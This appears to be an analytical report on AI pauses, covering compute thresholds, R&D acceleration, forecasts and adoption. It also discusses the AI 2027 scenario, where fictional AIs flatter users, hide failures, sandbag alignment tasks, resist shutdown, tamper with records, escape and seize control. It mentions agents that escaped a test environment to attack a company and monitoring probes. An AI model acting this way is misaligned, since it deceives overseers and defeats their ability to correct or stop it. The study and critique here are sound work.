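The possible jump in effective compute after a pause grows quickly with the pause's length. At 30-fold growth a year, six months of stored progress would produce a 5.5-fold increase, and two years would produce a 900-fold increase. The 900-fold figure is surely too high, since nobody would keep improving algorithms and buying chips at full speed for two years without training anything large.

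The most common reply to the overhang argument is that companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so a long stop would also reduce investment. This reply is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI companies now have many paying customers and would keep buying chips to serve them. Restarting could also be slow. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute takes a year longer to build than the one before, so a company that had cancelled its data centres could not get them back at once. Researchers who had not trained a large model for two years would probably also make expensive mistakes on their first attempt.

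In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for overhangs in other technologies, meaning cases where progress stopped and then jumped back to its old trend because something useful had accumulated in the meantime. He found none. This is some evidence against an overhang in AI, but few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on an input like computer chips, which other industries keep improving whether or not anyone trains AI.

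Another commenter objected that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. If that is right, moving faster now would shorten the time before takeoff without making takeoff itself much longer.

Overhang can cancel the delay from a pause, but it can't by itself make advanced AI arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. It can, however, make the arrival more sudden. A government could reduce that risk by lifting a cap in steps instead of all at once.

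### How fast AI is improving now

The worked example uses average growth rates from past years, but at least one leading company now seems to be moving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

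That estimate rests largely on AECI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR could not say whether the difference arose because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

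METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the assessment on trust.

The effect of a moratorium depends more on the cause of the acceleration than on its exact size. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. If they are right, a cap on the size of training runs would leave most of the speed-up in place, at least until researchers needed better models to help them. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

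Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, which also speeds up progress. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone raises the speed of progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and research compute raises it by 100%. Some of this disagreement is about whether to credit AI for the extra chips, since the company might not have bought them without AI's help. The disagreement matters for policy because, on Tadepalli's account, regulators could slow progress a good deal by limiting research compute, even if they let AI agents do as much of the work as before.

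In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one Gemini 4 model to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

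There may have been a real acceleration at Anthropic and little at Google DeepMind, which would fit METR's lower figure for the whole industry. Alternatively, Google DeepMind's measure may have missed something, since Kavukcuoglu's remarks came only about a month later.

Other measurements also suggest acceleration, though not in every area. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several kinds of trend line and finds clear acceleration on several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, mostly in programming and mathematics. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while the measured capabilities of its models have not improved correspondingly faster. Researchers do not yet agree on the reason for this difference.

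Well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, most of the evidence for a doubling comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

### What smaller training runs mean for compute thresholds

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more, since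 the disclosure covered only "most" of the models.

California's frontier AI law starts at 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a rule with this threshold could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

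A lower threshold helps for a while. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, they cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would cover smaller developers who pose less risk.

MIRI's draft treaty would limit training to 10^24 operations, which would easily stop these models, since training one with 10^26 operations would exceed the limit a hundredfold. But if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers could train an equivalent model within the limit after about 2.6 years, unless the draft's restrictions on research slowed them down.

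The figures also matter for inspectors. At half their maximum speed, about 23,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, and about 2,300 could complete one of 10^25. backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on finding and monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. The worry is most serious for plans that would publish new algorithms and rely on monitoring to prevent their misuse. It is less serious for an agreement that bans unmonitored clusters of more than 16 chips, since even 2,300 chips is far above that limit.

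Companies have begun looking for measures that track capability better than compute does. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone could encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which might bring other safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of their ability to evade monitoring and of the share of AI development done by AI.

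### Slowing research instead of training

Some proposals target research directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, outlines two main ways to do this. It also describes a complete temporary pause and a limit on estimated risk.

Under the first, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which they would publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators often can't tell safety research from capabilities research, so the project relies on publication to remove the incentive to cheat. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would pay for the compute and then give the results to its competitors.

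The project ran its forecasting model with these rules starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumed that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute, for an effective total of 10%. It projects that most of the extra time would come at relatively low levels of capability. The project would prefer to have that time later, when the risks are higher and more capable AI could help with safety research.

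Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. Suppose companies would otherwise spend two thirds of their compute on capabilities, as in Dean and Larsen's example. Cutting that share to 10% would slow progress to about 43% of its former speed if the amount of labour stayed the same. But by then AI agents would supply much of the labour, and they would run on the same restricted chips. If labour fell as much as compute, progress would slow to about 15% of its former speed. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. Under these rules it would take between three and a half and ten years, though a growing supply of chips would shorten both times.

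The second rule would let companies use AI for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal. The faster progress is, the more the rule slows it. With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, a nine-month-old model is about 13 times behind the newest one. If progress ran at twice that pace, it would be about 160 times behind. In AI Futures Project modelling, progress under this rule is therefore faster than under the compute rules at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

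The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it starts. Rules that began well before AI could automate software engineering would delay that milestone more than they would lengthen the takeoff after it.

How long one country can slow down depends on its rivals. The project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models and algorithms. MIRI's drafters guessed about six months. On either estimate, a slowdown in the US alone could delay the worldwide arrival of advanced AI by at most about a year. An international agreement could delay it for much longer, but it would leave more idle compute, which the project compares to "dry tinder" because a very fast takeoff could follow if the agreement collapsed.

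### When forecasters expect advanced AI

The shortest current forecasts extend recent trends. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, but he lists several things that could prevent it, including a decision to stop the companies.

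Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. The researcher Ege Erdil gave one of the later estimates, a median of 2040 for full automation, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil still saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

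| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Does it assume no moratorium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, November 2026 | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | Plausibly end of 2027 | In effect, because it extends a trend |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | Possibly within a year | Yes; a stop is one way to avoid it |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Full automation of software engineering | Medians from 2027 to 2030 | Not stated for the medians |
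| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Not stated |

The estimates vary partly because they use milestones that differ greatly in difficulty. AI could do nearly all of one company's research years before it could do every job. Most of the remaining variation comes from disagreement about whether research will keep accelerating or be slowed by shortages, such as too few chips for experiments.

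A forecaster's overall median date for advanced AI accounts for the chance of a moratorium, so it is slightly later than their median assuming no moratorium. As long as a moratorium looks unlikely, the difference is probably small compared with the other uncertainties.

Forecasters also revise their timelines by large amounts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the same group's previous model had. Three months later, the AI Futures Project moved back towards shorter timelines, and its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median forward from late 2029. A six-month cap on training would change the arrival date by much less than the December revision changed the forecast, so it would be very hard to tell from the arrival date whether the cap had delayed anything.

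## What happens in scenarios where AI speeds up its own development?

Scenarios try to describe how the world would get to advanced AI, which a forecast of the date leaves out. The best-known is AI 2027, in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and exceeds people at everything by December of that year. It has two endings, one in which AI later kills nearly everyone and one in which a small committee controls it. AI has so far progressed at perhaps 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, but most of the steps that lead to catastrophe come later in the story and can't be checked yet.

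### What a detailed story is good for

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes, mostly month by month, how AI might develop from 2025 onwards. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people.

Writing a scenario in which AI takes over requires details that an abstract argument can skip. The writer has to decide which AI does it, what its goals are, who notices, and why they fail to stop it. Readers can then point to the step they don't believe.

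Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has only about a 17% chance (0.8^8 ≈ 0.17). Readers can easily feel that detail makes a story more likely, because a vivid account is easier to imagine than a vague one. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his co-authors tried to get the big points right and filled in details they knew were unlikely. They put the chance of their AI ending up with the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%.

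A scenario made up only of the most likely next events is also too calm. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it never happens in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is only about 37%. Lifland thinks the scenario should probably have included more surprises. Many surprises, such as a war over Taiwan, would slow AI down, so a scenario without them will tend to place AI advances too early. The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

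### From automated coding to automated research

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its competitors by three to nine months and focuses on building AI that can do AI research. The scenario measures the resulting speedup with a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks that researchers without AI would need to match one week of OpenBrain's progress on algorithms.

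| Date in the story | Model | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Runs experiments almost as well as top experts, but is worse at choosing them | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders, faster and at lower cost | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 |
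| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Exceeds every human at AI research | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. The paper assumes that about half of normal AI progress comes from more compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by about (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times. A high multiplier also uses up the available improvements sooner. In the paper's example, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 normally halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but if only five to ten halvings are possible, progress would stop after 18 to 37 days.

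Many people doubt the larger multipliers because research needs experiments, which require chips. AI 2027 allows for this. In March 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at 50 times human speed, roughly equivalent to 15 million people, and progress is 50 times as fast.

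Even a 50-fold speed-up may be too much to expect. If researchers spend a fixed share of their time waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, that speed-up is possible only if the share is 2% or less. But better researchers can choose more informative experiments and run fewer of them. Greenblatt's formula, in which labour counts for slightly more than compute, gives a higher figure than the story. If OpenBrain started with 3,000 researchers, roughly its whole staff in early 2026, then 15 million would be 5,000 times as many, and 5,000^0.55 ≈ 108. Nobody has tested the formula at anything close to these numbers. The size of the speed-up depends mostly on how far good ideas can replace experiments, and current estimates of that are guesses.

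The AI Futures Project has since moved a little towards the doubters. In mid-2026 it changed its forecasting model to account for a company having to train new AI models before it can benefit from better methods. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a more direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

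These results weaken the scenario less than they appear to. In January 2027, Agent-2's research taste, meaning its skill at deciding what to study, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. The doubtful part is the next eight months, when OpenBrain's AI goes from that level to the best in the world. The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Inventing a new method is probably harder. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before suggests that AI can speed up research without being original.

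### Signs of misalignment

OpenBrain trains its models mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. The training process can reward honesty only where it can check the answer, and elsewhere it rewards whatever looks good. Agent-3 flatters users, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. This somewhat resembles Epoch AI's test, in which the models overstated in their write-ups what they had achieved.

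In the AI 2027 scenario, misalignment has worsened by September 2027. Agent-4, an AI built by the fictional company OpenBrain, wants to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown, and it understands that OpenBrain wants something else. It secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

The safety team sees only hints of this. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes that monitor the model's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. But such probes give false alarms, and each result on its own could have a harmless explanation.

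The hints are faint partly because OpenBrain decides in March to let its models reason in long strings of numbers, called neuralese, instead of written English. Neuralese could carry over 1,000 times more information, but people can't read it. AI 2027 accepts that misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the story more hopeful, if models still reasoned in mostly honest English when they automated AI research. METR's investigators could read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so this safeguard still existed then.

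Training might not produce an AI like Agent-4, and AI 2027 states that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals early advanced AI would have. Sceptics can point out that very capable models have been in wide use for some time with few serious harms. Known failures also look more like cheating for a good score than long-term plotting.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects progress to be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to follow. He thinks the Hugging Face attack combined behaviours that researchers had already seen separately, and he expects AI with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously. The race ending requires an AI that keeps its own goals through training and hides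 them, which goes well beyond such an attack.

### The vote and the race ending

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's concerns to the *New York Times*. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. Some researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese company using a model stolen from OpenBrain, is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, and the committee votes 6–4 in both.

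In the race ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that hide the warning signs, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to be loyal to it. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause treaty, but the American president refuses because the US is winning. During 2028 both countries let their AIs build robots and weapons on a huge scale. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange what looks like a peace deal, in which an AI they design together replaces them both. In mid-2030 that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

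This ending needs eight links, which rest on very different amounts of evidence:

1. AI automates coding in early 2027. The authors extrapolated a measured trend, so this link has the best support.
2. Automated coding leads to automated research within months, despite the shortage of chips. This is an assumption of their model.
3. Training gives AI lasting goals that conflict with its developers' goals. This is also an assumption, with some indirect evidence behind it.
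4. People in charge see warning signs and continue because a rival is close. Companies and governments have often behaved like this, but nobody has faced this particular choice.
5. Agent-4 makes its successor loyal to itself without anyone noticing. The authors imagine this, since people do not yet know how to give an AI chosen goals reliably.
6. Governments hand weapons and industry over to AI. This is imagined too, though military competition makes it plausible.
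7. No other powerful AI defends people, because China's is misaligned as well. This is imagined.
8. The AI is able to kill almost everyone and gains by doing so. This is the most speculative link.

Multiplying probabilities along such a chain can also understate the risk, because people are not always safe if one link fails. Lifland thinks that once everyone defers to misaligned AI, human extinction would follow one way or another, and that the biological weapons are just one possible mechanism. But if the second or third link fails, most of the later ones fail too.

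Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the last steps of the scenario. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) points out that the story gives one side extraordinary new technology while the defenders seem to have only today's. If both sides had such technology, Buterin thinks, a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. As part of the defense, he wants individuals to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in this ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, or at least not in time. This reply is convincing within the story, but it means the takeover depends heavily on alignment failing everywhere at once.

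### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the connection that Agent-4's copies use to share memories. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They then build Safer-1, which reasons in English. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by that time. To keep America's lead, the president forces the trailing US companies to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

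In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028 and superintelligence by April, only about four months later than in the race ending, where superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Later in 2028, when superintelligence already exists, the US and China agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only AI that obeys their treaty. Neither ending includes a global moratorium, though diplomats discuss one in December 2027. The story therefore compares two outcomes without a moratorium, and in the better one a single company pulls back briefly while its government removes its domestic competition.

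The better ending still requires a lot of luck. Researchers have to solve alignment in about three months, and by the time they build a superintelligence they have only one chance to get it right. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried for a while to write a good ending in which a longer slowdown left more room for error, but could not make the geopolitics seem realistic. Kokotajlo has admitted that Agent-4's failure to resist being shut down is another weakness.

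The slowdown ending of AI 2027 has been criticized as optimistic, but its writers say they never meant it as a plan. It describes how people would be most likely to stay in control from a very bad starting point, and the writers considered the race ending more probable. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident of disaster than they were. Even when everything goes well in the scenario, ten to twenty executives and officials end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history.

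### When several companies are nearly level

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) changes two things in the AI 2027 scenario. Three American companies are within a month of each other in AI development, and the AI system Agent-4 resists its shutdown. The variant keeps the original dates so that readers can compare the two stories.

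The companies compete for customers as well as for the best research, so they release powerful models sooner. One of these models removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The public and Congress are therefore already alarmed when evidence against Agent-4 leaks. Meanwhile, a second company, Elaris, has produced Elara-3, a model that is mostly aligned. The government has the two models test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its records and obscures the results, but the president has it shut down anyway.

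By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has allied with China's leading model. It later escapes and posts its own weights online, and more than a dozen governments begin using it to avoid depending on the US. An Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre brings the world close to war. The misaligned AIs estimate only a 10% chance of taking over, so they bargain with Elara-3 instead and leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe.

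The bargain also leads to a moratorium, which neither ending of *AI 2027* includes. At the start of 2028, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The economy suffers badly, even though companies had been using only 13% of AI compute to serve customers. The data centres gradually reopen as methods of checking compliance improve, and a speed limit replaces the ban at the end of the year. Refusing an early moratorium can evidently lead to a later one on much worse terms.

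Veld thinks close competition increases the risk by making companies reluctant to slow down, while wider release reduces it by alerting society. He thinks having more kinds of AI could help or hurt. The story's happier result does not show that competition is safer, because Veld also assumed that alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. He describes himself as more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. In a comment on the story, Kokotajlo finds its events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

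### The contrast case in AI 2040

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding such outcomes. In it, the US and China make a deal that slows AI down and delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The ten-year gap assumes a strict, verified deal that holds, so it does not estimate what a typical agreement would achieve. The date without a deal is more informative because it shows how the forecasters' expectations have changed. In the 2025 race ending, superintelligence arrived in December 2027, more than two years earlier.

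Critics find the plan too hopeful because it needs more cooperation between Washington and Beijing than either has shown. Kokotajlo told Axios, "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even if the audience probably won't listen. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that researchers who keep sharing ideas might find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One author was open to tighter restrictions on research if governments became willing, but thought that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

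### How the predictions have held up

The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The second assessment, in mid-2026, put it at 70 to 90%. The table gives some of the individual results. Its last row also uses Kaplan's December disclosure about Anthropic.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
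|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's distance behind the US in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
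| Training compute of a leading model | 4 × 10^27 operations for Agent-1 | Under 10^26 for most Claude models of 2026 |

AI 2027 was roughly right about capabilities but overestimated the size of the training runs needed to reach them. Its fictional Agent-1 model needed at least 40 times as much compute as most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The authors say their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, though they are unsure whether they chose a good measure of it. They also did poorly at predicting how much AI speeds up research, partly because they set the starting point too high. A reply from the AI Futures Project explains that when they wrote the story, they did not yet know of a METR trial in which programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The story predicted that AI would make research 1.9 times as fast by the end of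 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that, but it compares the company's recent pace with its earlier pace, when AI was already helping a little, rather than with research done without AI.

Participants in a 2025 survey also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview".

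The story's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At the graded pace of 65%, takeoff would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. The authors also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved their estimate to mid-2028. At the later grade of about 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo's median estimate for that milestone, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was mid-2028.

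In mid-2026 the group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some members had allowed for government intervention and others had not. Even without a moratorium, testing rules, waiting periods or a company's own pause would violate this assumption. In any of these cases, AI could arrive later than forecast without the forecast being wrong.

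Accurate early predictions in AI 2027 are weak evidence for the later parts of its scenario. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend trends in compute, revenue and test results, and AI 2027 stated from the start that its uncertainty increases greatly after that. Someone could agree with every prediction up to December 2026 and still reject the AI takeover it describes.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team first finds in January 2027 that a model might be able to escape and survive on its own, but sees no evidence that it would want to. In reality, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked another company in July 2026, six months before that date, though they were trying to get a better score, not to survive independently.

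## How fast do new capabilities reach the world if training continues?

AI companies can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability on the day of its release, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually match it within three to seven months. Organisations take far longer to change how they work, and in late 2026 AI still had no obvious effect on US productivity. Existing capabilities would keep spreading even if a moratorium on training prevented new ones.

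### Four dates in the life of a model

After a company finishes training a model, it starts using the model internally, then releases it, and eventually people use it widely in their ordinary work. Public debate is mostly about the release, but a model can affect outsiders before then. For example, OpenAI had not released the research model it mainly blames for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

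A new capability can be released long before it is widely used. ChatGPT users got access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, in 2024. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year later, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Usage rose dramatically only when OpenAI made GPT-5 switch to a thinking model automatically.

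| Date | What changes | Who can see it | What a training moratorium does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | The model exists | The company | Prevents new frontier models |
| Internal use begins | Staff and AI agents work with it | The company and any evaluators it admits | Leaves existing models in use, unless the rules also cover research |
| Release | Customers get access, or anyone can download it | Everyone | Lets companies release models they have already trained |
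| Wide adoption | People and organisations work differently | Statisticians, often years later | Lets existing models keep spreading |

A moratorium might speed up adoption for a while. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses about a fifth of its compute that way, so the pause would give it about five times the capacity to serve customers and a strong incentive to find more. Its engineers could also keep making the existing models cheaper to run.

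### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticised the 2023 pause letter, think society should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. If so, the speed of development matters less than most people in this debate assume, and governments have many chances to intervene later.

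They divide the process by which research changes society into four stages, each with its own limit on speed. Researchers first have to find new methods, and they tend to pursue the same few ideas. Companies then have to turn a capability into a reliable product. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their work, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam but that lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. Another of their examples, cited in the magazine Prospect, is hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which have often failed in real use.

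Next, individuals have to learn when to use a product and when not to trust it. Finally, organisations, laws and professional norms have to change, just as factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity. This last stage can take a very long time. US air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though its drawbacks are well known.

Narayanan also thinks slow adoption holds back invention. He argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. Since most of these limits lie outside the AI system, a company could not remove them by having AI improve its own design. Narayanan and his co-author therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they say that neither a disappointing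 model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

Amodei, who expects very different things of AI, provides some support in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the US or Europe, and he expects AI to overload that process unless governments reform it. Even if a company invented a hundred drugs in a month, patients would still wait years for them.

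The claim that adoption limits invention looks weaker than it did in 2025. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, which developers can train models on without waiting for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

The attack on Hugging Face is also a problem for the claim that harm comes only with deployment. Proponents of that claim could reply that running 1,200 agents freely on a company's own systems is a form of deployment. That seems fair, but then a policy aimed at deployment has to cover what companies do internally, and much of the regulation these proponents have in mind, such as medical liability, does not.

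Their thesis is hard to test because they decline to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, though they did say that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". The thesis also implies that many people could use AI for a long time before it raised productivity much, and there are now data on that.

### Use, work and productivity

Americans have taken up AI quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, based on polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos. This is probably the best evidence against slow adoption, since it measures regular use rather than how many people have tried AI out of curiosity.

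Surveys disagree about the total number of users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI at 62% in May 2026. That same month, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, although weekly use should be lower than overall use. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center put chatbot use at 49%, up from 33% two years earlier. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain most of the gap, and all three surveys found growth.

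Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes generative AI as reaching mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such comparisons because early internet users had to buy an expensive computer first, while a new chatbot feature reaches everyone at once. Access is therefore a poor measure of how much people use the feature or what they use it for.

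Narayanan makes the same point with figures from 2025. About 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875%. These estimates imply that people were about 25% more productive while using it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 8% of all work hours to raise productivity by 2%.

Early use was shallow in other ways too. In a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 20.9% of respondents reported that someone in their household had used AI as an assistant for work, but only 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person (USAFacts, *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*, 2026). Models have improved a lot since then, so these numbers are probably too low for late 2026.

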